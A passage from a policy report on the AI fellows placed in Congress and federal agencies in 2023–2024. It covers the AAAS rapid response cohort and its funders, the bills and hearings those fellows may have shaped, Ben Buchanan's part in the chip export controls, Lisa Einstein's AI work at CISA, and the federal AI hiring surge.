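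Parikh agreed, and within a few weeks AAAS had added six AI fellows to a class of more than 270. The "rapid response cohort" took two months from idea to launch, and the fellows were in Senate offices by October. AAAS had rarely run a fellowship on a single issue.

Mundie had a good point about timing. Applications for the regular AAAS fellowship close on November 1 for the class that starts the following September. If AAAS used the same date in 2022, everyone in the September 2023 class had applied at least four weeks before ChatGPT came out. But he was wrong that Congress would have no specialists. Horizon and TechCongress already had AI fellows there, and Wright, an AAAS fellow, was helping one of Schumer's main partners that same month.

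AAAS also loosened its entry requirements for the AI cohort. A bachelor's degree and five years of work were enough, so an experienced software engineer without a graduate degree could apply. Five of the six fellows had doctorates anyway, and two had worked at large technology companies.

The six went to these offices:

| Host office | Other technology fellow there in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | Horizon AI fellow |
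| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | Horizon AI fellow |
| Senate Banking Committee | Devanshi Nishar of TechCongress |
| Senator Ron Wyden, Democrat | Sophie Song of TechCongress |
| Senator Bill Cassidy, Republican | Matthew Spence of TechCongress |
| Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat | None identified |

Five of the six offices already had a technology fellow from another program that year. Song's listed subjects included "algorithmic accountability," and the other four fellows all worked on AI. The new cohort therefore mostly added expertise to offices that were already ahead, rather than spreading it across Congress. This fits Mundie's aim of helping the offices that were leading on AI, but offices with no one to ask about AI usually didn't gain an adviser.

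#### Who paid for it

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided roughly 35 percent of the money, according to AAAS. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals provided the rest. Mundie solicited gifts from people he knew at the companies and contributed a "small amount" himself. At the time he was advising Microsoft's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI, but he said the fellowship was entirely his own initiative and that he hadn't discussed it beforehand with any of the companies he worked with.

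These were Google's and OpenAI's first grants to AAAS. None of the five companies helped pay for the broader AAAS fellowship that year. That fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. AAAS told Bordelon that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, but this didn't satisfy critics of company money.

Horizon contributed $150,000 to start the program, which Zwetsloot said came from "leftover general funds." Grant records show Horizon giving AAAS the same amount in total, so that money was probably for this program. The gift also connects the two groups of fellows that Politico wrote about that fall, since Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon's launch.

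How much each donor mattered depends on the total budget, which can only be roughly estimated. At Horizon's 2023 base pay of $105,000, six fellows would cost $630,000 for a year, before benefits, training and administration. Thirty-five percent of that is about $220,000, a trivial amount for any of the five companies. Horizon's contribution would be nearly a quarter of the $630,000. The actual budget was probably larger, which would raise the companies' contribution in dollars and lower Horizon's share.

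### Fellows placed before the surge and in response to it

Few of the AI fellows working in Congress in October 2023 had been there when ChatGPT came out, though those who arrived later did not necessarily come because of it. Of the original three, Pan had become committee staff, Lin's term with Heinrich should have ended by the summer, and Katz was probably still a fellow.

Only the six AAAS fellows were clearly a response to the surge. Horizon had reviewed most applications for its 2023 cohort during 2022, so those fellows had generally applied before the surge and then looked for offices during it. TechCongress was already accepting applications for its June 2023 class when DemCast published its article on December 9, 2022, little more than a week after ChatGPT's release. Some of those applicants may have had ChatGPT in mind, but TechCongress would have run the class regardless. Without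 the new AAAS cohort, Congress would still have had about 14 AI fellows that October.

Even 20 is very few for an institution with nearly 3,500 legislative staff, the total Moore used in 2021. That is about one AI fellow for every 175 staff members. At the end of 2022 there was one for every 1,200 or nearly so, and the six AAAS fellows alone would be one for about every 580. These figures leave out AI work by regular AAAS fellows and would count anyone listed by two programs twice.

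The fellows were also concentrated in the Senate, where 16 of the 20 worked. Only one of the 435 House members, Bowman, had a personal-office fellow whose listed subjects included AI. The other three House fellows worked for two committees. The 20 fellows worked in just 15 offices and committees.

Permanent staff were in charge in the offices where the fellows worked. When Axios profiled the Republican aides handling AI in July 2023, it named seven permanent staff and mentioned two fellows as additional help. Young's legislative director, Lauren O'Brien, and legislative assistant, Dan Cheever, led his work on AI, and Wright assisted them. Rounds relied on Dan Adelstein, a national security adviser who had been with him since 2015. At the House Science subcommittee where Hurd had just started, the staff director, Cate Johnson, had worked for the committee or its subcommittee since 2017.

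## What fellows did on AI bills and hearings, 2023 and 2024

Fellows worked on AI in most of the Senate offices that led on the subject, but only one, Kiri Wagstaff, has publicly described helping to write a particular AI bill. She was an AAAS fellow with Senator Mark Kelly, and the bill, which was about AI literacy, never got out of committee. Other offices either confirmed that a fellow worked on AI but gave few details, or declined to comment. None of these offices' main AI bills became law in 2023 or 2024, although Congress did enact a military program like one that Senator Rounds had proposed.

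In the table, "confirmed" means the fellow, the office or the fellowship program described the work. "Presence" means a fellow was in the office while it worked on AI. "Inference" means outsiders suspected a role because of the timing or the fellow's background.

| Office | Evidence of a fellow's AI work | Main AI bill or plan | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Confirmed, including work on the bill | Consumers LEARN AI Act | Introduced |
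| Heinrich | AI assignment confirmed; presence only for the bill | CREATE AI Act | Approved in committee |
| Rounds | AI assignment confirmed; presence only for the bill | Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | Similar military program enacted in a defense law |
| Young | News report that an AAAS fellow helped draft AI legislation; limited AI role confirmed for the Horizon fellow | CREATE AI Act, as a cosponsor | Approved in committee |
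| Blumenthal | Inference | Licensing framework with Hawley | Never became a bill |
| Thune | AI assignment confirmed; presence only for the bill | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Approved in committee |
| Senate Commerce | Confirmed, but mostly on an earlier law | Reviewed other senators' bills | Approved several |
| House Science | AI assignment confirmed in general terms | AI hearings and the House version of the CREATE AI Act | Approved the bill |

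### Kiri Wagstaff's year with Senator Kelly

Wagstaff is a computer scientist who spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and helped operate a Mars rover. She described her fellowship in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a talk at Brown University. She had a panel interview for the AAAS rapid response cohort on August 15, 2023, got an offer three days later, and flew to Washington on August 30.

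Wagstaff worked on bills about NASA, commercial space and aviation as well as AI for Kelly, a former astronaut. On AI, she analyzed other members' bills, developed ideas for new ones and trained Kelly's staff to use the technology. She also met with constituents, companies and agencies. She told Oregon State University, where she taught, that she talked to agencies partly to find out where they needed more money or new laws.

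Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI bills, and Kelly gave feedback and set priorities. One idea was to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. The government's consumer.gov website had nothing about AI. In her talk, Wagstaff cited a law firm that had trusted court cases a chatbot made up. She had written research papers and grant proposals but never a bill, so she looked for a precedent. She found one in financial literacy, which has had a federal commission since 2003.

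The Consumers LEARN AI Act would have required the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy for AI literacy and run a public campaign in several languages. The government would also have published advice on using AI for purposes such as managing money, making health decisions or running a business.

Kelly, a Democrat, needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. One office objected that Kelly wasn't on that committee. Another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Rounds finally agreed, though he wasn't on the committee either. He and Kelly introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, about a month before Wagstaff's fellowship ended. House members introduced a matching bill in September, but neither chamber passed it.

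Kelly and Rounds revived part of the bill in May 2025 by combining it with a similar one from Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz. The new bill calls for a five-year campaign with advice on particular uses of AI, but it includes no national strategy or funding. *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, credits Young and Schatz with leading the bill. The Commerce Committee had not yet acted on it when Wagstaff gave her talk that July.

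Wagstaff shares credit for the bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, she writes that she worked with "an excellent team" to research and draft it and build support for it. In her talk, she thanks four colleagues by name, including Kelly's legislative director and general counsel. She was also encouraging other scientists to get involved in policy, which gave her a reason to stress how much one person can do. But her account is specific, and the basic facts about the bill are easy to check.

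Kelly's office didn't respond when Bordelon asked about its AAAS fellow in December 2023. Without Wagstaff's own account, the public would know only that Kelly's office had an AI expert on loan. Fellows in other offices that declined to comment could have done work the public doesn't know about, so those offices' silence doesn't show that their fellows did little.

### Heinrich and the CREATE AI Act

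Senator Martin Heinrich's office confirmed that its Horizon fellow worked on AI but did not confirm that the fellow worked on any particular bill. A spokesperson said that Heinrich "is the decider of the policy" and that the fellow always worked under senior aides, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The fellow was probably still Max Katz, whose assignment also covered energy, according to Open Philanthropy.

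Heinrich's main AI bill was the CREATE AI Act, which he introduced in July 2023 with Young, Rounds and Senator Cory Booker. It would have established the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers who can't afford their own, though the bill itself provided no money. According to American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*, the director of the White House science office would have chaired a steering committee, the National Science Foundation would have set up a management office, and a separate organization would have run the resource day to day.

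The Senate Commerce and House Science committees approved the bill in 2024, but neither full chamber voted on it. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version in January 2024 without the bill. Young reintroduced it in April 2026. A July op-ed in Fortune (2026) from Cognizant, a technology services company, urged Congress to pass it.

Katz's supercomputing work at NVIDIA suited this bill unusually well, and he may have worked on it, but no public source confirms that he did. The idea also predated his fellowship. A law enacted in January 2021 had already set up a task force to plan the research resource, and Heinrich had cosponsored the Senate bill behind that provision.

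### Rounds and the military bug bounty

Joel Burke was a fellow in Senator Mike Rounds's office. FAS describes him as a former AI fellow who supported the office on AI, technology and security. He was probably the Horizon fellow, since he wasn't in the AAAS cohort. He already had experience in Congress, because TechCongress had placed him with Representative August Pfluger in January 2022. Rounds's office didn't respond to Politico's questions about its fellows.

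Rounds introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act in 2023. According to American Action Forum, it had four main parts:

- a report on how financial regulations apply to AI and where they leave gaps
- a "bug bounty" program, in which the Defense Department would reward people for finding flaws in its AI systems
- a study of vulnerabilities in military uses of AI
- a report on sharing data within the Defense Department

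The bill didn't pass on its own, but the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 included an AI bug bounty program for the Defense Department. Wagstaff lists the program among the AI provisions that became law in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). This is the closest match between a new law and a bill from one of the offices in the table. Rounds served on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual defense bill, and Dan Adelstein was his longtime national security adviser. Rounds and Adelstein are at least as likely as a fellow to have originated a military provision, and Burke's biography doesn't mention the program.

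### Young's two fellows

Young's office played down its Horizon fellow's work on AI. A spokesperson told Politico that the fellow, a biosecurity specialist, was spending more time on Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The office had a reason to minimize the fellow's role in AI, since the questions were about a controversial funder, but its description fits the fellow's specialty.

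The evidence is better for Duncan Wright, the AAAS fellow who was helping Young's office draft AI legislation in July 2023, but Axios didn't connect that work to a specific bill. Young cosponsored the CREATE AI Act, which came out the same month. Wright might have worked on that bill, a later one, or something Young never introduced.

### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

Heinrich, Rounds and Young joined Majority Leader Schumer in running nine AI Insight Forums in the fall of 2023, with more than 150 experts in all. Wagstaff said each forum brought together 20 or more people from companies, universities, unions and civil society groups, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary hearing. Only senators and their staff could watch.

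Photographs from the September forum, which journalists couldn't attend, show at least two Horizon AI fellows in the room, one from Heinrich's office and one from Rounds's. Politico reported this as a sign of the fellows' growing role. But the organizers had invited relevant Senate staff, and a fellow covering AI for one of the hosts would be an obvious person to send. The photographs don't show whether the fellows suggested guests, wrote questions or just took notes.

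In May 2024, the four senators published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate AI roadmap. They recommended that Congress work toward spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. They also asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and, if needed, to require transparency, testing or explanations for high-risk uses of AI. To bring AI experts into government, they encouraged committees to use the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

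The roadmap was a list of nonbinding recommendations to Senate committees. It endorsed the CREATE AI Act and the financial regulation report from Rounds's bill, so any fellow who had worked on either could claim a little of the credit for the roadmap. Its spending target came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that had issued its final report in 2021. The roadmap doesn't list its drafters, and none of the fellows discussed here has publicly claimed to be one.

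### Blumenthal and AI licensing

The claim that a fellow influenced Senator Richard Blumenthal is based on inference. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley released a framework that would require companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive had called for licensing. Critics thought licensing would protect leading AI companies with ties to Horizon's original funder, so they saw the placement as a conflict of interest.

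Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't tell Politico whether the fellow was helping to develop the licensing plan, saying only that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy" and puts consumers before industry. A technology fellow could easily have worked on the plan, which was the office's biggest AI proposal.

Blumenthal could have heard about licensing without a fellow. He chaired the subcommittee where Sam Altman proposed it in May 2023, probably before the fellow arrived, since Horizon's second cohort started that summer. In April, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the foundation may still have had influence, but by a different route from a fellow in Blumenthal's office.

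The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and Congress never voted on it. The Senate roadmap didn't call for a licensing system, although three of the four senators who wrote it had a Horizon fellow in their offices.

### Thune and the alternative to licensing

Kelsey Ritchie Frierson of TechCongress was already working on AI for Senator John Thune when he and five other senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on November 15, 2023.

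TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024) describes the bill as an effort to promote innovation while making the most consequential uses of AI more transparent, accountable and secure. Companies with the riskiest systems would have certified to the Commerce Department that they met its standards. They wouldn't have needed a license in advance, so Thune's approach was considerably lighter than Blumenthal and Hawley's. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate didn't vote on it.

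Bordelon wrote that Thune's fellow was working to craft AI policy, so she was probably involved in the office's main AI bill. But neither Bordelon nor TechCongress says what she did, and an office can give a fellow one part of a subject while a permanent aide negotiates the bill.

Senator John Hickenlooper, another sponsor, also had a TechCongress fellow covering AI, Anita Rao. Public accounts of 2023 mention no fellow from TechCongress, Horizon or the AAAS AI cohort in the offices of the other four sponsors, Amy Klobuchar, Roger Wicker, Shelley Moore Capito and Ben Ray Luján. The bill had six sponsors, and its text doesn't record whose staff wrote which section.

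### Fellows on committee staffs

#### Senate Commerce

A Senate Commerce Committee aide gave the clearest description of a Horizon fellow's work, telling Politico that the committee's fellow, almost certainly Julia Pan, had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. That 2022 law subsidized American chip manufacturing and authorized more federal research, including on AI.

As a fellow, Pan did work on AI policy, but mainly in connection with a law that Congress had passed before ChatGPT came out. She would have been a regular staff member by the time the committee approved the Heinrich and Thune bills in July 2024, so any work she did on them came after the fellowship that had brought her to the committee.

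The committee's Republican staff also had a fellow covering AI, Andre Barbe of TechCongress, but no public source links him to a particular bill.

#### Senate Banking

Serena Booth, another member of the AAAS rapid response cohort, advised the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Her *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* focuses on how existing laws apply to AI. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down for a loan. Booth argues that this effectively prevents lenders from basing the decision on deep learning, whose results are hard to explain, even though the law never mentions AI.

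Banks and other financial firms often buy AI and cloud computing from technology companies. Booth also points out that two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, lack the power to examine and regulate these suppliers. She proposes that Congress give that agency the same power the other five have.

The roadmap also asked committees to make sure financial regulators had the tools to enforce the law on AI. This overlaps with Booth's concern, but she doesn't claim to have influenced it. Her account is better evidence of what a technical fellow can contribute to a committee, because she could tell its staff where a new AI law would duplicate an old one and where a small amendment would be enough.

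#### House Science

A spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its Horizon fellow worked "under the direction of policy staff" on the committee's AI priorities, which included innovation, American competitiveness, and transparent and fair AI development. TechCongress said its fellow there, Wes Hurd, worked on AI research and standards for the research and technology subcommittee's Republican majority.

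The full committee held a hearing on AI in June 2023. In October, Hurd's subcommittee and another held a joint hearing on managing AI's risks. The fellows were well placed to help prepare the October hearing, but the committee didn't say whether they did. Hurd also worked on some of the same subjects as the subcommittee's staff director, Cate Johnson. According to Axios, Johnson covered the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards.

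### Letters, hearings and requests to the GAO

Fellows' work on bills is easier to trace than the rest of their work because bills have numbers, sponsors and published texts. Few of the TechCongress fellows in Shorr's 2018 evaluation had worked on bills. If the AI fellows of 2023 were similar, a list of bills would miss most of what they did.

Confirmed examples of this other work are rare. Wagstaff attended AI hearings and briefings and talked with agencies about their needs. In her talk, she explains that Congress can oversee agencies by holding hearings, giving them feedback and asking the GAO for reports, but she doesn't say she wrote any particular hearing question or GAO request. The roadmap supported a report by the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, on federal laws and rules that affect AI innovation, but doesn't credit any staff member with the idea.

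The evidence on Senate hearings seldom shows more than that a fellow was present. On March 8, 2023, the Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI, where Venkatasubramanian (2023), a computer scientist and former White House adviser, testified. Jasmine Suarez, a TechCongress fellow, covered AI for the committee's Democratic majority. But she had probably joined the committee only a few weeks earlier, after orientation and the search for an office, so permanent staff may have planned most of the hearing before she arrived.

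Outsiders have also inferred fellows' influence from letters. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks's office had a Horizon fellow in 2025 while it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about NVIDIA and China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon's profile of a different fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is more informative because it says she supported export controls during her fellowship.

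Politico reported evidence from individual offices and also quoted an Open Philanthropy web page, which said that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues." The page describes what the program expected of its fellows in general, so it isn't evidence of what any of them did for Heinrich or Blumenthal.

### Did fellows change what offices did?

The most active offices were already interested in AI before their fellows arrived. Heinrich co-founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, three years before Katz joined his office. Ambrose (2023) reported that Heinrich and Rounds already led the caucus when Schumer chose them and Young to help develop AI legislation. Heinrich also had his own views on how to regulate AI, and told The New Republic that looking to the European Union was unlikely to produce a bill that could get 60 votes in the Senate.

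In 2023, Senator Ron Wyden's office had a TechCongress fellow working on algorithmic accountability, and Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of automated decisions. The fellow may have improved the 2023 text, but Wyden had first introduced a version of the bill in 2019. A Wyden aide told Bordelon that the senator sets the direction of the office's technology work.

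Offices without known AI fellows also wrote many AI bills. TRP lists 17 introduced in the House in 2023. Representative Jamaal Bowman, the only House member known to have had an AI fellow in a personal office that year, isn't listed as a sponsor of any of them. Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to require labels on AI-generated material, and Representative Ted Lieu led a bipartisan bill to create a national commission on AI. Lieu was one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, according to TIME, and in January 2023 he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written.

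Hearings show a similar pattern. Of the 16 House hearings on AI that TRP lists for 2023, the Science Committee held or helped hold two, and a Judiciary subcommittee held three. The other eleven took place in the Energy and Commerce, Oversight, Armed Services and Homeland Security committees, where no AI fellow appears in the public lists for that year. Some of these offices and committees may have had regular AAAS fellows, whose subjects are mostly unknown. Even so, Congress would clearly have produced many AI bills and hearings without the fellows discussed here.

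Fellows may have influenced the content of bills more than whether offices wrote them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI." A fellow in such an office has a lot of room to suggest what to do. Wagstaff worked in much the same way, bringing Kelly a list.

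Her bill also shows how hard it is to say what would have happened otherwise. Young and Schatz introduced their own bill for an AI literacy campaign in 2024, so the Senate would have had a bill on the subject even without Wagstaff. Kelly's version also had a national strategy and a longer campaign, and those differences are a reasonable measure of what Wagstaff and her colleagues added. The senators dropped the strategy when they merged the two bills.

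None of this changed the rules for AI companies in 2023 or 2024. Oregon State University's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Expert in the U.S. Congress* notes that members introduced more than 300 AI-related bills in that Congress. Wagstaff's list of what became law is mainly military programs, research, and ways for agencies to use AI, such as helping to train air traffic controllers. She summed up the result as "No AI regulation action." The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, banned posting intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but none of the fellows discussed here has a known role in it.

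Better evidence would have to come from inside the offices. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so researchers can't request a senator's drafts as they can an agency's personnel agreements. Offices have good reason to credit the member for everything, and former fellows have some reason to emphasize their own part. It would help to interview both about the same bill, especially if researchers could also compare early drafts with the final text.

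Fellows also competed with many lobbyists for members' attention. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI and related issues in 2022, 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024. The 2023 figure is about 110 lobbyists for every AI fellow in Congress, though most of the lobbyists also worked on other issues. The AI fellows probably helped check lobbyists' technical claims, as earlier TechCongress fellows had, but this is hard to confirm because offices don't publish notes from their meetings with lobbyists.

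## What agency and White House placements did for executive action

Agencies and the White House can act on AI without a new law, so people on loan to them had a better chance of seeing their work take effect. Ben Buchanan, on loan from Georgetown University, helped design the October 2022 limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. Lisa Einstein, who joined CISA through the Open Philanthropy fellowship, led the agency's AI work from 2023 until she resigned in February 2025. There is little public record of what most other agency fellows did.

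### Ben Buchanan and the chip export controls

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House jobs between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, on an IPA assignment to help develop the administration's AI policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws these details from records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

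The records also show who paid Buchanan, which is rarely known for IPA assignees. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore appear to have covered the cost, whereas officials had arranged for Schmidt Futures to provide funding for Marc Aidinoff.

Buchanan started as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defense staff, and later became the White House special adviser for AI. He still had that title in December 2024, when he spoke at an event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). An IPA assignment can last four years, so one could have covered his whole time in the White House, but the Examiner doesn't report whether it did.

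In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Semafor, a news site, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the administration's effort to restrict chip exports. Matheny had left the White House four months before the rule came out. Other officials also worked on the rule, and nobody outside the government can tell how much Buchanan contributed. Still, none of the 2023 congressional fellows has been publicly credited with a comparable role in an AI policy that took effect.

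#### The charge of a conflict of interest

Critics charge that a White House official with ties to a donor pursued a policy wanted by a company the donor had invested in. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the think tank's money. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Buchanan and Matheny joined the administration. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the export controls.

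Parts of this chain are weak. Anthropic sent its letter more than two years after the October 2022 rule, so the letter shows that the company liked the policy but not that it had asked for it. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers also helps Anthropic's American competitors. As in Schmidt's case, the criminal law on conflicts probably didn't apply, because Moskovitz was only a donor to the home employer.

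Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the 1970 act to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for comment from Matheny, who now runs it, but didn't print any.

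The Examiner concedes that ties to CSET don't mean its donors dictated anyone's views. But it argues that donors often support people who already agree with them, which gives the donors' preferences more weight in government even if they never ask for anything. Buchanan's reply doesn't answer this objection, though the objection would apply to almost any expert from a think tank that depends on one foundation.

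The Examiner also reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. In May 2025, the administration dropped a broader rule from January 2025 that covered sales to most of the world, not the 2022 controls on China.

#### The 2023 executive order

Buchanan's part in the October 2023 executive order is harder to determine, because the Examiner links him by name to the chip controls but otherwise only to AI policy in general.

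Matheny had a connection to the order from outside the government. In a September 2024 letter to him, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially Section 4. That section required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work to the government. Cruz, then the committee's top Republican, said Matheny had openly admitted that RAND helped the White House. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND could contribute to the order without lending the White House any staff, so tracing fellows and IPA assignees misses some of outside experts' influence.

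### Lisa Einstein at CISA

Einstein was the only AI specialist among the three fellows whom Open Philanthropy placed in agencies in 2022. That year she became executive director of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee at CISA, the Homeland Security agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. She became CISA's senior adviser for AI in 2023.

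It isn't clear when her fellowship ended. The Open Philanthropy fellowship could last 24 months, so she may still have been a fellow during her first year as senior adviser. According to GovCon Wire, her LinkedIn profile also lists a staff fellowship at FAS. FAS lent people to agencies under the 1970 act, and Open Philanthropy had planned to pay some fellows through partner organizations, so FAS may have been her formal employer at first.

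The main document associated with Lisa Einstein is CISA's AI roadmap, which the agency published in November 2023, two weeks after the executive order. Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein* credits her with leading its development and implementation, while Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) says only that she helped craft it. CISA said in a press release that she had led its AI efforts since 2023, and its director, Jen Easterly, called her "central" to them. These accounts may all come from Einstein or her employer, but they agree that she had a leading part.

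In the roadmap, CISA (2023) treated AI systems as software to which ordinary security practices still apply, and wanted manufacturers to take responsibility for making them secure. It set out five lines of effort:

- using AI in the agency's own work
- helping others adopt secure AI systems
- protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI
- working with other agencies, foreign governments and the public
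- building AI expertise in the agency's workforce, partly by recruiting interns and fellows

The roadmap describes tasks more clearly than results, and CISA admitted that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find. For its critical infrastructure work, it proposed counting publications and engagements that raised awareness of AI risks, but that count could rise without the infrastructure becoming any safer.

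Einstein also ran two projects with more concrete results. She facilitated the first AI tabletop exercise between the government and private companies. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an imagined incident. She also led a pilot, required by the executive order, that tested how well AI tools could find software flaws. CISA sent the pilot's results to the White House at the start of August 2024, the same week she became CISA's first chief AI officer.

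The executive order required several agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, but CISA wasn't one of them. Einstein told Axios that CISA was creating the job to "institutionalize our work." She would also be able to set up an AI office, as banks, water systems and electricity companies were increasingly asking CISA how to use AI safely. She had gone from a temporary placement to a senior post in about two years, an exceptional outcome for an agency fellow.

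### Other agency fellows

The other two agency fellows of 2022, Jess Rogers at the Defense Department and Katarina Watney at the Department of Health and Human Services, worked on biosecurity, so it is unsurprising that neither is publicly credited for an AI document. Open Philanthropy announced where they started but not how long they stayed.

Even less is known about the fellows who came after them. Politico's 2023 list of Horizon hosts included the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named Defense. Politico's list included former fellows, so its Homeland Security entry could have referred to Einstein and its Defense entry to Rogers. Neither article described what fellows at the three departments did or credited them with a policy.

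Cruz gave a different list in 2024. He wrote that Moskovitz was using the 1970 act to pay fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. His letter to the Commerce Department, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites a New York Post article for this claim and gives no names, so it adds little evidence.

### The AI talent surge

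The executive order also tried to reduce the government's dependence on luck and personal contacts in finding AI experts. Section 10.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the White House 45 days to decide which kinds of AI talent that agencies needed were the highest priority and to set up a task force to speed up hiring. The task force was to help agencies use fellowship programs to fill gaps. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed simpler hiring rules for AI jobs.

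OPM then allowed agencies to use **direct-hire authority**, which lets them skip the usual process of rating and ranking applicants. It also allowed temporary appointments of up to four years for work on the order. The Department of Homeland Security used direct-hire authority to recruit for its AI Corps, a planned group of 50 technologists.

The task force reported its first results in April 2024. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives these figures:

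| Route into government | Hired October 30, 2023, to March 31, 2024 | Planned April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular agency hiring | More than 150 | Not given |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 |
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 |

Only 21 of the roughly 172 people hired in those five months were fellows. The US Digital Service, a White House team that improved public-facing government technology, hired experienced technologists rather than fellows. If the summer plans worked out, the two fellowship programs would have brought in 86 people by the end of August.

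These hires included lawyers, program managers and technical recruiters as well as AI specialists, because the task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles. It expected only 35 of the year's new fellows to work specifically on AI, with another 51 in enabling roles. Agencies also reported their own numbers.

By late July 2024 the White House had reported more than 200 hires, according to Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. The task force's plans implied at least 244 by the end of August, not counting further agency hires. Both published totals are minimums and may not count the same jobs, so they can't show whether hiring had fallen behind.

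Agencies were short of AI staff even though many people wanted the jobs. In the two weeks after Biden signed the AI executive order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI and related roles. Agencies said they needed over 350 people beyond the 500 they planned to hire by September 2025. In a small survey of 161 federal employees, more than half said their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

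GAO checked 13 of the order's AI management and talent requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them as of June 2024. Those requirements included organizing the task force and issuing guidance, and meeting them didn't mean agencies had enough experts.

Some fellows did move into AI policy, including from government-funded fellowships. Olivia Zhu, who had worked at Microsoft and Amazon, joined the government as a Presidential Innovation Fellow and by July 2024 was assistant director for AI policy at the White House's OSTP.

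#### Who did the work the order required?

The task force's count left out IPA assignees, although the same report called the 1970 act an "excellent, but underutilized" way to bring in experts. Cruz raised this omission in July 2024. He noted that the order had directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, and asked how they had met its early deadlines with only about 150 new AI staff. He suspected they had relied on people paid by outside groups.

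Cruz asked the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation to explain. The Commerce letter requested the name, title, duties and written agreement of everyone working there under the 1970 act or a similar program. It also asked how many existing employees had taken on AI work.

A simpler explanation is that agencies already had thousands of employees who could write guidance or run a public consultation. Cruz acknowledges in his letter that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing staff extra duties. The small number of new hires is therefore weak evidence that borrowed staff did the work. They may still have done it, but the government published no list of them to check.

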